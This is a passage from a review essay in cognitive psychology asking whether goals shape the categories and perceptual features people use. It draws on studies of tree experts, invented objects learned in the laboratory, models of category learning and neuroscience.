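| Short names / long names | 9.7 | 311 |

A traveller who cares about the weather should distinguish Britain from the Continent, while one who cares about prices should distinguish capitals from other cities. Travellers can choose which they care about, but preferring to group cities by whether they are capitals doesn't make that grouping a better guide to the weather. The length of a city's name doesn't help predict its temperature. It helps a little with prices, but only by accident in these six cities, and the pattern would probably disappear with sixty.

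Values can also affect categories in a less legitimate way. Suppose York's tourist office moves York into the group with Brussels, Paris and Barcelona, and calls the group "warm cities". The error for temperature rises from 4.2 to 6.5. The tourist office may well gain, but only because travellers have a worse idea of where it is warm. So caring about temperature differs from caring about which cities people call warm.

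This division of labour fits the building-block claim, since goals only choose among the features and don't change them. But the table already had columns for temperature and price, and a newborn has no such table. We still need to explain where the columns come from, and that may be most of the problem. The work on natural latents suggests that the world's own structure may pick out certain variables.

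Values may also determine which columns there are. The parent who had managed a child's peanut allergy for years had a column that the other travellers lacked. The facts about peanuts determine what goes in that column, but the goal seems to have given the parent a reason to learn a new feature, not just to select among features that everybody had.

The line between honest and dishonest categories is also less clear than it looks. Which cities the tourist office calls warm is a fact about the world too, and someone might want to predict it. Even if this fact is useless for predicting anything else, that alone doesn't make the category bad. In the world of birds and tools, "valuable things" predicted only value, yet anyone would want that category in a fire. The tourist office's category must be bad because it misleads people about something they care about.

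People use categories for more than prediction. A customer who asks a builder to put a heater in a room may not mind whether it burns gas or runs on electricity. "Heater" groups things that would satisfy the request equally well, even if they have different parts and break in different ways. Categories can also help create the patterns that people use them to predict. Coins and banknotes, for example, are money only as long as people treat them as money, and because people do, anyone can predict that a shop will accept them.

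A defender of the prediction account could extend it to goal-derived categories by treating satisfaction and regret as features. The customer would then be predicting which objects would make the room warm, and the family in the fire would be predicting what they would regret losing. This may be true, but the account then covers these categories only because it includes the goals among the things to be predicted.

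### People who predict from a single category

Even when the task is clearly to predict, people don't always follow Anderson's model. The visitor who saw a bushy tail in the hedge thought the animal was probably a fox but might be a cat. If the village's cats were so nervous that they always ran away, the probability that the animal would run should rise from .71 to .89. A visitor who thought only about foxes would say .9 in either case.

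Murphy and Ross tested this in 1994. In a typical experiment of this kind, people see coloured shapes drawn by several children. They are told that a new drawing is a square and have to predict its colour. One child drew most of the squares, but another drew some too. Murphy, Chen and Ross (2012) say in *Reasoning with uncertain categories* that the ideal approach is to combine information from both categories, which here are the two children's drawings. They report that people in the 1994 work generally did not do this, and that changing the properties of the less likely category had no effect on their predictions.

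Ross and Murphy, in *Category-based predictions*, examined whether people forgot that they were uncertain. They used stories that mentioned two possible identities for an object, and found that people used only one of them even when the story emphasized the uncertainty.

Later results are more mixed. In the five experiments by Murphy and colleagues, most people relied on the likeliest category, but one group consistently combined the information correctly. Murphy and Ross pointed out in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction* that the earlier studies had concluded that people reason from a single category because they found no effect. Using a method that could classify individual answers, they found conditions in which people used more than one category.

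People may also predict features without using categories. If most of the squares the children drew are blue, a person can predict that a new square will be blue without considering which child drew it. Anderson's model does not allow for this, because it treats shape and colour as independent within each child's drawings. *Predictions with Uncertain Categorization* proposes a rational model without that assumption and reports two experiments whose results agreed with its main predictions. In *An Exemplar-Model Account of Feature Inference from Uncertain Categorizations*, Nosofsky (2015) instead proposes that people compare a new thing with remembered examples. In this model, once they decide on its category, the label becomes a new feature of the thing and affects which examples seem similar.

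None of this refutes the idea that categories exist to help with prediction, just as a bathroom scale that is off by a kilogram is still for weighing people. But it does weaken the argument that we can discover what people's categories are like by working out what an ideal predictor would do. It also suggests another way goals could affect predictions. If people often rely on a single category, what they expect of a thing may depend on which of its categories their goal brings to mind. This may happen with foods, which people class both by kind and by the occasion for eating them.

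### Adding information and a hierarchy

MacLellan and colleagues (2026) keep Anderson's general approach but change two of his assumptions. They propose that people learn the categories that have the most mutual information with the features of the things they meet, whereas Anderson used squared error. They also arrange categories in a hierarchy, so the same creature can be a robin, a bird and an animal, while Anderson put each thing in only one category.

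Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For categories C and examples X, it is

I(X, C) = Σ p(x, c) · log [p(x, c) / (p(x)·p(c))]

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Corter and Gluck had already shown that an information-based version of their measure ranks categories in almost the same way as the original.

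In the world of birds and tools, everything fits one of four equally common descriptions: winged and valuable, winged and worthless, wingless and valuable, or wingless and worthless. That makes two bits of uncertainty. Knowing whether something is a bird or a tool removes one bit, and so does knowing whether it is valuable. By this measure, the two ways of dividing things are equally good, because feathers and a beak can be inferred from wings and so add no further uncertainty.

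If each feature counts separately, the division into birds and tools again scores higher than the division by value, with three bits rather than one. The extra bits come from counting the same information three times. Counting it repeatedly is reasonable for someone who may be asked about any of the features, but then the advantage of taxonomic categories depends on which questions people expect.

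MacLellan and colleagues tested their account with a version of Cobweb, a program that Douglas Fisher designed in 1987. Fisher and Langley had also based a model of how people form concepts and judge typicality on Gluck and Corter's analysis. Cobweb sorts each new example down a tree of concepts. At each branch, it can put the example into an existing concept, create a new one, merge two concepts or split one, and it uses whichever option gives the most mutual information. To predict a missing feature, it combines the predictions of many concepts, from specific to general, and gives the most weight to those most informative about the example.

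In one experiment, people sorted descriptions of fictional individuals into members of two clubs and members of neither. Age, education and marital status determined the right answer, while surnames and hobbies were irrelevant. People were best at classifying the individual most typical of each club, even if they had never seen that description before, and Cobweb reproduced this result. In another experiment, with geometric shapes, the order of Cobweb's predictions correlated at .95 with people's confidence, compared with .91 for Anderson's model.

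These are good fits, but the researchers had some freedom in choosing the model's settings. One setting controls how strongly Cobweb assumes, before seeing much evidence, that all values of a feature are equally likely. They used 1 for the clubs, 0.1 for the shapes and 2 for a third experiment, in which people learned to sort nonsense words and at first got the exceptions wrong. With values below 0.6, Cobweb classified the exceptions correctly from the start, so it didn't reproduce the early errors that this simulation was meant to explain.

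Nothing in the account represents a goal. Some older models include weights for how much attention people pay to each feature, but this one does not. It did well without them in the club experiment, where surnames and hobbies predicted nothing, so the statistics alone were enough to show that they didn't matter. In a fire, however, the family has to ignore whether something has feathers, even though that feature predicts a great deal about it.

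The hierarchy doesn't solve this problem either. It can hold robins, birds and animals because each of these contains the one before. But if the tree first divides things into birds and tools, the valuable birds are on one branch and the valuable tools on the other, and no single concept lower down can contain them all. Someone could still collect them by searching each branch for whatever is valuable, much as Barsalou's diner searches familiar kinds of restaurant for a view of the sunset. But the decision to look for valuable things would have to come from outside the tree.

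## Do people with different goals share the same underlying knowledge?

A landscaper choosing a street tree wants one that will look right and stay clear of the electrical wires. The parks worker who maintains it has to prune it and clear up whatever it drops. A botanist may care mainly about which other species it is related to. All three know a great deal about trees, but they have spent years using that knowledge for different purposes. Psychologists have studied these real counterparts of the removal man and the burglar in some detail.

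### Sorting trees

Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran (1997) studied how tree experts in the Chicago area sort and reason about trees. *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) describes the sorting task and reports a further study of 24 of the experts. Five were taxonomists, who worked mainly in research and education, nine were landscapers and ten maintained trees in parks. Each expert received cards with the names of 48 local species and put together the trees that "go together by nature", in as many groups as they liked. They then combined their groups into larger ones and split them into smaller ones to form a complete hierarchy.

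The taxonomists' hierarchies correlated at .97 with the scientific classification, and none of their groups related to human purposes. The landscapers made the most groups that did, such as street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. The maintenance workers' main practical group was weed trees, which have weak wood, drop messy fruit or grow where nobody wants them. Participants put the tree of heaven, which grows in cracks in the pavement, in a weed group 14 times.

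The experts' work affected how they sorted the trees, but most groups, across all the experts, were still botanical or based on the form of the tree, and a statistical test found a consensus about which trees were similar. The sorting task only shows which features people chose to use, so experts who sort differently may still share the same underlying knowledge. For example, a landscaper who puts an oak among the shade trees may also know which other trees are oaks.

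### Good trees and bad trees

Lynch and colleagues then asked the same experts, and 20 undergraduates, to rate how good an example of a tree each species was. Barsalou had found that central tendency predicted such ratings better than ideals did in taxonomic categories, but ideals were the better predictor of the tree experts' ratings. The experts ranked the white oak, which grows to about 65 feet, highest and the grey dogwood, which grows to 13 feet, lowest. They also gave weedy trees low ratings.

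The table shows how strongly three measures predicted each group's ratings when other measures were held constant. It leaves out plus and minus signs, so it doesn't show that experts rated tall trees higher and weedy ones lower.

| Predictor | Taxonomists | Landscapers | Maintenance workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weediness | .50 | .45 | .55 |
| Height | .60 | .57 | .26 |
| Resemblance to other trees | .09 | .22 | .31 |

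The taxonomists' figure for weediness is the most useful one for the claim that people with different goals share the same knowledge. The taxonomists had made no practical groups, yet weediness predicted their ratings about as well as it predicted the landscapers'. They apparently knew which trees were weedy but didn't use that distinction when asked what goes together by nature. However, there were only five taxonomists, and they might have disliked something that weedy trees have in common, such as their lopsided shape, without thinking of the trees as a nuisance.

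The three groups' ratings also agreed fairly well overall, with correlations of .75 to .81. Height mattered less to the maintenance workers, but it is unclear how this relates to their goals. Tall trees give more shade, but the experts rarely mentioned shade as a concern. Lynch and colleagues suggest that height may matter because it distinguishes trees from shrubs and other plants. If so, some of the apparent influence of goals on these ratings has another source.

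The undergraduates' ratings depended almost entirely on how familiar they were with a tree's name. Their top choice was the Amur maple, which the experts ranked 46th out of 48. Few of the students had heard of it, but they had heard of maples and probably assumed it was much like the others. The students were rating names, though, and someone who doesn't know which tree is the hackberry may still be able to see that it differs from an elm. So the ratings don't show that people learn little about the trees they see all their lives unless they have some use for them, which would count against the prediction claim.

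The landscapers, taxonomists and maintenance workers rated the sugar maple the second-best example of a tree. A note in the same paper mentions a fourth kind of expert, local ecologists, who consider it a destructive weed because it can grow in the shade and then blocks the sun from oak seedlings, which can't. The two ideas of a weed serve different goals, but both could be built from ordinary facts about trees, such as how strong their wood is and how much light they need. Finding out whether the experts share those facts would require asking the maintenance workers which seedlings survive in shade and the ecologists which branches come down in a storm.

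### Predicting which trees will get sick

People may sort things to suit their work but use a common taxonomy to predict something new, though only some of the evidence fits this idea. The landscapers in the 1997 study fit it because, according to Lynch and colleagues, they sorted trees by practical dimensions but used scientifically relevant ones to reason about unfamiliar properties. The maintenance workers don't fit it, since they used the same organization for both tasks.

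Reasoning about disease fits it even less well. In *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996) told Chicago tree experts about two new diseases and asked which was likely to affect more other kinds of trees. In one example, disease A affects the eastern white pine and the weeping willow, while disease B affects the white birch and the river birch.

Someone relying on taxonomy should choose disease A, because pines and willows are so different that a disease attacking both probably attacks a wide range of trees. Disease B might affect only birches. Taxonomists chose the more varied pair 86% of the time and landscapers 71%, but maintenance workers chose it only 27% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Almost all the maintenance workers chose the birches in this example, often because birches get sick easily and are planted everywhere,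 so the disease would have many chances to spread.

That is a sensible answer, and it doesn't suggest that the maintenance workers failed to notice that two birches are alike. The researchers had worked out which pairs were similar from the experts' own sorting. The workers seem to have thought that susceptibility and numbers mattered more than similarity. Many landscapers and some taxonomists also gave reasons of this kind on at least some questions. The maintenance workers generally had less formal schooling than the other groups, so the difference may not be entirely due to their goals.

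Coley and colleagues had found a similar contrast between students at the University of Michigan and the Itzaj Maya of Guatemala, who farm and hunt in the rainforest. On questions about mammals, the students chose the more varied pair 96% of the time and the Itzaj 35%. One Itzaj woman thought that a disease of rats and mice would spread further than one of tapirs and squirrels. She said that rats and mice live close enough together to infect each other, whereas tapirs and squirrels would probably have needed something like a bat to bite them. The Itzaj understood the general idea of varied evidence. When buying several bags of corn, they preferred to inspect one cob from each of two bags rather than two from the same bag.

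The students could not have reasoned like the Itzaj woman without knowing which animals associate with each other, and they knew little about the local wildlife. She and the students did differ in what they knew, but they had also had very different opportunities to learn it, so the difference need not come from their goals.

People can also reach the same conclusions from different knowledge. In another experiment from the same chapter, Itzaj and American students judged how far a property would generalize. Both groups generalized more confidently from one kind of oak to all oaks, for example, than from oaks to all trees. The Itzaj may have drawn on long experience with local plants and animals, but Coley and colleagues think the students relied largely on language. From a name like "red oak", you can learn that red oaks are one kind of oak, so you can expect oaks to have a lot in common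 even if you couldn't recognize one. Agreement about an inference is therefore weak evidence that people know the same features that would justify it.

### Knowing something and thinking of it

When two experts give different answers, one may lack some knowledge, or may have it but not think of it. Suppose two anglers have a few seconds to say how pike and perch affect each other. One says that pike eat perch. The other says the same but adds that perch eat young pike. The first angler may not know this, or may have thought only of adult fish because those are the ones he wants to catch.

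To find out, the researcher can remove the time pressure and ask specifically about young fish. If the first angler now gives the same answer as the second, they share the knowledge but organize it differently. If he still has no idea, he lacks the knowledge. Medin and colleagues examined this distinction in 2006 by comparing Menominee Native American and majority-culture fish experts in Wisconsin. They attributed the differences mainly to how the experts organized their knowledge and how easily it came to mind, rather than to what the experts knew.

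This supports the sharing claim, but a slow answer is imperfect evidence that the person already had the knowledge. An angler who had never thought about what eats young pike might work it out on the spot from the size of a perch's mouth. In that case, he would have known enough to infer the feature but would not have had the feature itself, or at least not in a form he could use quickly.

Two people who habitually group foods differently may still know the same features of those foods, since one person can switch between groupings. *(Category) Learning by Doing* (Chin-Parker, 2010) cites 1999 work by Ross and Murphy in which people recognized both taxonomic groups, such as breads and vegetables, and goal-related ones, such as snacks and breakfast foods. They used both kinds to group foods and make inferences, and which kind they relied on depended on the inference. For example, someone wondering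 whether oatmeal contains gluten will think about other grains, whereas someone wondering whether a hotel will have it at eight in the morning will think about breakfast.

### Giving people a goal in the laboratory

Tree experts chose their jobs and have done them for years, so experts with different goals also differ in training and experience. An experimenter can avoid this confound by giving people unfamiliar objects and assigning their goals at random.

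Jee and Wiley studied this in 2007 with invented creatures. As Chin-Parker describes the study, participants saw a line drawing of each creature above a list of information about its nutritional value and its ability to avoid predators. They first organized the creatures by appearance. Some then learned to identify nutritional value, while others learned how the creatures escaped predators. As they learned, the property they were learning about became more important to how they organized the creatures and judged their similarity. The same kind of shift did not occur when people used the materials without a clear goal.

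But the information was written under the pictures, so participants did not have to discover any features. Chin-Parker and Birdwhistell (2017), in *Category learning with a goal*, used objects whose features were less obvious. They built "flux capacitor boards" out of old electronics, each with nine posts and various components. Some posts were open and others had a cap with a hole drilled in it. The two types of board differed in their mix of posts and in how the components were arranged around the posts.

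One group of 18 people attached wire connectors, which went either over an open post or into a drilled one, so they needed to look at the posts. Another 19 attached rigid connectors, which had to fit between or around the components, so they needed to look at the arrangement and could ignore the kind of post. Nobody told either group that there were two types of board. A third group, with 18 people in the final analysis, learned to label the boards "positive flux" or "negative flux".

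Each person worked with each of eight boards twice, then looked at photographs of pairs of new boards and said whether the boards in each pair were the same type. The table gives the proportion of pairs each group called the same.

| Pair of boards | Wire connectors | Rigid connectors | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and arrangement both match | .94 | .86 | .83 |
| Only the posts match | .90 | .15 | .46 |
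| Only the arrangement matches | .04 | .86 | .36 |
| Neither matches | .01 | .11 | .19 |

After sixteen rounds with the same boards, people in the first two groups gave nearly opposite answers to the questions in the middle rows, a large effect for such a short task. But people with the same goal also differed from each other. In the group that learned labels, five people went by the posts, four went by the arrangement and the other nine had no clear preference, although all of them had studied the same boards.

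Each type of board also had a conspicuous extra part: a piece of computer memory in one corner for one type, and a stack of silver clips in the opposite corner for the other. This part perfectly predicted the type of board and therefore which connectors would fit. When Chin-Parker and Birdwhistell replaced it with something else, people who had learned labels rated the board as a clearly worse example of its type. Those who had used rigid connectors rated it no differently, and those who had used wire ones lowered their ratings only marginally. This looks like evidence against the prediction claim, since people seem to have missed a highly predictive feature that their task didn't require.

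They may still have noticed it. A person could remember the silver clips clearly and think they were irrelevant to the type of board. Chin-Parker and Birdwhistell acknowledge that their results cannot show whether people came to represent the features differently or learned to ignore some of them.

Looking at a feature is also not enough to make it important. In a second experiment, thirty people attached wire connectors to boards. For half of them, a single connector fitted the middle posts of every board, so they had to look at those posts to attach it but never had to use them to choose a connector. They later judged a board with altered middle posts to be a better example of its type than one with altered outer posts. The other half, whose choice of connector did depend on the middle posts, did not judge the boards with altered middle posts to be better examples. This second group may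 have paid more attention to the middle posts because choosing a connector took more effort.

Chin-Parker and Brown (2019), in *Task Goals Structure Conceptual Acquisition*, tested the same idea with 67 people and large plastic keys. The shape of a key's head determined which of two devices it fitted. After fitting the key, participants pushed a tool through a hole in it to press a button. For half of them, the shape of the hole determined which tool would work, while for the rest either tool would do. When they later sorted miniature keys, 42 participants made just two groups. About two-thirds of those who had needed to choose a tool sorted by the hole, while about two-thirds of the others sorted by the head.

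The ratings of altered keys give a better idea of what people had learned. On a scale from 0 to 100, both groups gave the original keys about 85. When the hole had the wrong shape, people who had needed to choose a tool gave the key 35, and those who had not gave it 51. So even the second group took off about 34 points for a feature their task didn't require them to learn, and the goal mainly affected how much weight people gave it. Some of this learning may have happened after the task, though, because everyone then practised naming the two types of key, and the shape of the hole was one way to tell them apart.

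Goals can also affect how easily people combine features they already know. Chin-Parker and Birdwhistell describe a 1991 study by Pazzani in which people saw pictures of someone with a balloon. People learning an arbitrary label found "small and yellow" easier to learn than "an adult is holding it or someone is stretching it". The second rule was easier for people learning which balloons would inflate, since adults have stronger lungs and stretching a balloon makes it easier to blow up. Everyone could see the sizes, colours and adults in the pictures, and only the ease of learning the rule changed, as we would expect if the building-block claim is right.

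### What people already have in common

As with the removal man and the burglar, agreement among these people is weak evidence about learners in general, because they already had much in common. The Chicago experts had learned the same names for the same local trees, and everyone in the laboratory could already recognize a hole and tell whether a piece of metal would fit through a gap. The Itzaj provide a wider comparison, but they also have human senses and needs.

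The differences described here concern only what people group together, rate highly or mention first. Disagreement would be much more informative if, after the same experience, one person could not learn to use a feature that another found obvious.

Chin-Parker's boards could provide a stricter test. After people had used the rigid connectors for a while, the experimenter could give them the wire ones and compare them with people who had handled the boards just as often without attaching anything. If the experienced group learned to use the posts as quickly as the other group, their earlier goal would not have stopped them from learning what they needed. If they were slower, the experimenter would still have to find out whether they couldn't tell the posts apart or had just got used to ignoring them.

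## Does learning to categorize change the features themselves?

People who ignore a feature often sort things the same way as people who cannot perceive it, so it is hard to say what Chin-Parker's participants learned about the posts on their boards. The building-block claim can still be true if goals affect only which features people use. But if learning a category leads people to perceive new features, the features available to them depend partly on what they have had to categorize.

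Suppose someone is learning to grade coffee beans. At first she sorts mostly by size, but after some training she reweights the features and sorts mostly by colour, which she could see all along. She may also sharpen a feature by learning to distinguish two shades of brown that used to look the same to her. And she may create a feature by starting to notice a twist in the seam of some beans that she had never perceived as a separate thing.

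Only the creation of new features directly contradicts the idea of a fixed stock of features. Sharpening keeps the same dimensions, but it can still count against the claim that features are shared, because a trained grader can use a difference that an untrained one cannot see.

### Reweighting

Nosofsky gave a precise account of reweighting in the 1980s. In his model, people classify a thing by its similarity to examples they remember, and the similarity of two things x and y depends on how far apart they are on each feature. In a simple version,

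similarity(x, y) = exp(−Σᵢ wᵢ·|fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y)|)

where wᵢ is the share of attention that goes to feature i, and the shares add up to 1. Identical things have a similarity of 1, and the figure falls towards 0 as they become more different.

Suppose the removal man and the burglar would both rate three objects as follows, on scales from 0 to 5.

| Object | Heaviness | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Painting | 1 | 4 |
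| Print | 1 | 1 |
| Bronze statue | 4 | 4 |

The removal man gives .9 of his attention to heaviness and .1 to value. For him, the similarity of the painting and the print is exp(−.1 × 3) = .74, and the similarity of the painting and the statue is exp(−.9 × 3) = .07. The burglar, who gives .3 to heaviness and .7 to value, gets .12 and .41 for the same pairs. The removal man therefore puts the painting with the print, and the burglar puts it with the statue, even though they agree about every number in the table.

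The model would give the painting and the print a similarity of exactly 1 if the removal man paid no attention to value, or if he had no idea that one was worth more than the other. Schyns and colleagues point out that lacking a feature has the same effect on behaviour as giving it an attention weight of zero. To show that a feature is new, a researcher therefore has to rule out that the person already had it but gave it no weight.

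A model like Nosofsky's also needs a list of features, and for everyday objects the list may be fairly short. In *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures of three objects at a time, from a set of 1,854, and asked them to choose the odd one out. The researchers collected about 1.5 million choices. A model with 49 dimensions captured most of the variation that any model could have explained.

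That gives some support to the expressibility claim, because there are only 49 features and the researchers did not choose them with any particular goal-derived category in mind. But the model pooled the choices of thousands of people, so we can't conclude from it that any two of them had the same dimensions. The researchers also did not give participants different goals. Some of the dimensions, such as being related to food or being valuable, reflect what people want from objects, so a short common list is not evidence that the features on it are independent of human purposes.

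### Sharpening

Early evidence for sharpening came from a 1949 study in which Lawrence rewarded some rats for choosing between rough and smooth surfaces and others for choosing between black and white ones. When the rats later had to go left for one texture and right for the other, those trained on texture learned faster. As Schyns and colleagues note, this does not show that the surfaces felt any different to the rats, which may just have learned to pay attention to texture.

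Goldstone's 1994 experiment was a better test. People spent a long time learning to categorize squares by either size or brightness. They then saw pairs of squares and judged whether they were physically identical, a task in which the categories no longer mattered. People trained on one dimension judged it more accurately than people trained on the other dimension or not trained at all. The improvement was greatest at the boundary between the two categories, but it also occurred for squares within a single category.

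In one case, people also became worse than untrained people at telling squares apart on the dimension that had been irrelevant. This bears on the sharing claim because it suggests that a goal can weaken a feature as well as improve one. But it was only one case, and even this task required people to attend to the squares and remember them briefly.

Learning to categorize can make things in the same category seem more alike, or things in different categories seem less alike. Psychologists call this learned categorical perception. Language seems to have similar effects outside the laboratory. Japanese speakers find it hard to distinguish "r" from "l", which do not count as different sounds in Japanese, while English speakers distinguish them easily.

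In *The Influences of Category Learning on Perceptual Reconstructions*, Dubova and Goldstone (2021) tested 63 students for these effects using computer-generated fish. The fish varied along two dimensions, one made by blending photographs of two snapper species and the other by blending photographs of two javelin fish species. Half the students learned to sort the fish into two categories along the snapper dimension, and the rest learned to sort them along the javelin dimension. On about a fifth of the trials, after categorizing a fish, students also had to copy it by moving a mouse until a second fish matched it. The original stayed on the screen so that they did not have to remember it.

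Each group copied the dimension relevant to its categories more accurately than the other group did. The effect accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the analysis, which is reasonable for a short experiment.

Copies were also predicted to stay away from the boundary between the categories and to shift towards the most typical fish in each, but these two effects were less reliable. Neither was statistically significant in the main analysis, which left out 27% of the remaining copies because they looked like guesses. Both were significant in an analysis that left out only 2%. Dubova and Goldstone think the main analysis had too little data to detect the effects, but because the results depend on which copies are left out, the effects need to be tested in another experiment.

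A more general objection to studies like this is that if training made every fish in a category look more typical, it would change the look of both the original and the copy, so people would still match them correctly. Art experts overlooked a similar problem when they suggested that El Greco painted elongated figures because his eyesight stretched everything he saw. His eyesight would have stretched the canvas too, so figures that matched his models would have looked right to him and normal to everyone else. Firestone and Scholl argued that some experiments on perception involve the same mistake.

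This objection applies to the two shifts in how the fish looked, but not to the improvement in accuracy. Students who had been categorizing by the snapper dimension may have been more accurate simply because they watched it more carefully while moving the mouse. Dubova and Goldstone acknowledge that theories of selective attention also predict this improvement, so it may be an example of reweighting.

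They report that learned categorical perception replicates across several methods of measurement, including similarity ratings and same-or-different judgements. They also say that most effects of training with feedback remain controversial. Researchers disagree mainly about whether the effects belong to perception or to memory and decision-making, rather than whether they occur.

### Creating a feature

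Schyns and colleagues think that psychologists have rarely found new features because their experiments have rarely given people a reason to create any. A typical experiment uses red squares and blue circles, whose features are obvious from the start. A student radiologist, by contrast, has to learn which of the many blotches on an X-ray to treat as features.

In experiments from the early 1990s, Schyns and Murphy used lumpy objects called Martian rocks. Before training, participants disagreed about how to divide a rock into parts. They then learned categories whose members all shared a few neighbouring lumps, while the other lumps were random. When participants later outlined the parts of a rock, they tended to outline the lumps that defined the category, even where the rock's shape suggested dividing it somewhere else.

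Schyns and colleagues think it simpler to suppose that people create features for such parts when they need them than that people already had those features and only gave them more weight. An outline with 20 bumps has 380 possible parts, counting only continuous stretches. If people already had a feature for every possible part of every lumpy object, they would have an enormous number of features, most of which would never be useful.

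In Schyns and Rodet's 1997 experiment, people learned to categorize "Martian cells". Cells in category X contained a blob of a certain shape, x, and cells in category Y contained a blob of another shape, y. Cells in category XY contained x and y side by side, so the two could be seen as one larger blob. Every cell also had other, irrelevant blobs. One group learned X, then Y, then XY, while another learned XY first, then X and Y.

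Both groups learned to classify all three kinds of cell. Schyns and Rodet then showed them new cells in which x and y were present but not touching.

| Order of learning | Category people chose when x and y were apart |
|---|---|
| X, Y, XY | XY |
| XY, X, Y | X or Y |

The group that learned X and Y first apparently treated any cell that contained both x and y as an XY cell, wherever the two parts were. For the group that learned XY first, an XY cell was one that contained the larger blob, and moving the halves apart destroyed that blob. A computer simulation led to the same interpretation, using two features (x and y) to represent what the first group had learned and three (x, y and xy) for the second.

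This is a problem for the sharing claim, because people who had learned the same three categories seem to have ended up with different features. It is less clearly a result about goals, though, because only the order of learning differed. Two people with identical goals could therefore have different features because of what each learned first.

### Are new features combinations of old ones?

The obvious reply is that a person who seems to create a feature has only combined old ones. The larger Martian blob, for example, is x next to y. If everyone already had "next to" as a feature, the group that learned XY first gained no new feature and only gave weight to a relation that the other group ignored.

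The reply must be right in one sense. Schyns and colleagues accept that anything a person can see must be a function of the pattern of light on the retina, so no visual feature is new at that level. Their claim is about the features people use to categorize. Hummel and Kellman (1998), in *Finding the Pope in the pizza*, a commentary on their article, ask what it would mean for a new feature not to be derivable from existing ones. Dawson (2002), in *Feature development, object concepts, and the scope slip*, argues that the mind can have a fixed basic architecture and still learn to detect new features.

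A new feature can make a category's rule much simpler even if it only combines old features and so adds nothing they could not already express. Suppose you have to judge whether two gloves make a pair, and you can see only whether each is for the left or the right hand. You can't tell from either glove alone. Adding up points for "left" doesn't help either, because two left gloves would score higher than one, but only one makes a pair. Once you can see directly whether the gloves are for the same hand, the rule becomes trivial. Schyns and colleagues make this point with XOR, a standard problem in learning theory.

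In another commentary on Schyns and colleagues' article, Abdi, Valentin and Edelman show how much combining old features can achieve. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main ways in which a set of images varies. Each component is a weighted sum of pixels, and so a combination of old features, yet some components distinguish the sex or race of a face. Components computed from white faces made Japanese faces look more alike than white ones, much as people often find faces of other races harder to tell apart. The features depended on which faces the method had processed, but the method found them without using categories.

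Some new features fit this description less well, because they seem to come from splitting an old one. Colours vary in saturation and brightness, and people normally find it hard to attend to one without the other, but they can learn to separate them with training. Someone could still say that both dimensions were in the stock all along, but then the stock includes features that the person could not use before training.

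The combination reply is testable if its defender lists the old features in advance, because researchers can then check whether those features are active when a person perceives the new one. Schyns and colleagues suggest doing this with priming, which tests whether seeing one thing makes a person quicker to respond to another. If the group that learned XY first sees the larger blob as a combination of x and y, seeing it should make them quicker to respond to x. If it does not, they probably do not perceive the blob by combining the parts. But if the defender may add features after seeing the results, the reply becomes untestable, just as the expressibility claim does.

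Perruchet and Vinter (1998) raise a different objection. They accept that people create new features but argue that this doesn't require categories, because the features are a by-product of paying attention to what people encounter. They report data from learners who had not been told which category anything belonged to. Schyns and colleagues themselves mention that people get better at telling complicated scribbles apart just by looking at them repeatedly. These findings fit the prediction claim, because learners with different goals who saw the same things would develop many of the same features.

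Children provide some evidence that the task matters as well. *Flexible feature creation* (1998), another commentary, reports that preschool children readily search for new features when a task demands it. They do not always succeed. Thibaut asked six-year-olds to distinguish creatures with a group of three legs and one separate leg from creatures with two groups of two. They did this easily when the legs always looked the same, but failed when the legs varied in size and angle. All the children could presumably see the legs and gaps, but they lacked a way of seeing the grouping that did not depend on the legs' size and angle, even though the task gave them a reason to look for one.

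### Where tasks affect the brain

If a goal changed the features themselves, its effects might appear early in the brain's processing of an image, but if it only changed how people use the features, the effects should mostly appear later. The primary visual cortex (V1) is the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, comes much later in this processing and is important for planning and following rules.

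In 2001, Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues taught monkeys to sort computer-generated blends of cats and dogs. Many cells in the prefrontal cortex responded similarly to all the "cats" and differently to the "dogs", even when a cat and a dog near the boundary looked very similar. After the researchers retrained one monkey with new boundaries that cut across the old ones, the cells' responses matched the new categories. In a later comparison, the same group found that responses in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area that responds to complex shapes, depended more on what the animal looked like. So the category changed, while an earlier stage continued to supply shape information that could support either way of sorting.

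Barrett and Miller's *Categorization is ‘baked’ into the brain* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues that made a similar comparison between brain areas. Brain activity stretched the dimensions relevant to a task, so that things that differed on them produced more distinct patterns. The stretching was most prominent in the lateral prefrontal cortex, though the study also sampled several visual areas and other parietal and frontal ones. Giving a feature more weight in Nosofsky's equation also stretches the distances along it, so this is close to what reweighting should look like in the brain.

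Barrett and Miller cite several studies in which the responses of cells in V1, an early visual area, varied with context. But later areas send signals back to V1 that can change these responses, so an effect there may occur late in processing, and its timing matters as much as its location. Barrett and Miller mention that an area further along the visual pathway can respond differently to different categories within about 100 milliseconds, and list this among the findings their own theory still has to accommodate.

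### Categories that come before perception

Barrett and Miller propose that the brain begins with a rough plan for action, based on memories of similar situations, and predicts what it will sense if the plan is right. These predictions form a temporary category, and incoming signals get their meaning by matching or correcting them. Barrett and Miller think the order is largely wrong in the traditional account, where the brain detects lines and edges, combines them into objects, compares the objects with categories in memory and then chooses an action.

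A summary by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences gives the example of meeting a dog. In an unfamiliar neighbourhood, your brain may already have prepared to avoid being bitten, so you perceive the dog as something to back away from. On your own street, it may have prepared for you to kneel and stroke the neighbour's pet. On this account, you don't first identify the dog neutrally and then think about what to do.

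Much of the evidence is anatomical. Signals from the senses pass from many small cells to fewer, larger ones with more connections, so the brain has to compress them and loses detail. This compression ends in a ring of areas called the limbic cortex, which also helps control the heart, the gut and other organs. Feedback signals travel from there towards the sensory areas, expanding from a general summary into detailed predictions. Barrett and Miller estimate that about 90% of the connections in V1 carry feedback. The relay station between the eye and V1 also receives more signals from the cortex than from the eye.

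They add that feedback is often present before sensory signals arrive, and that the brain influences some of those signals as early as the retina. Cells throughout the cortex respond to different things in different contexts, so a cell's activity has no fixed meaning, such as "edge here". They also cite studies of brain rhythms in which slower waves, associated with goals and context, seem to restrain the faster waves associated with sensory detail.

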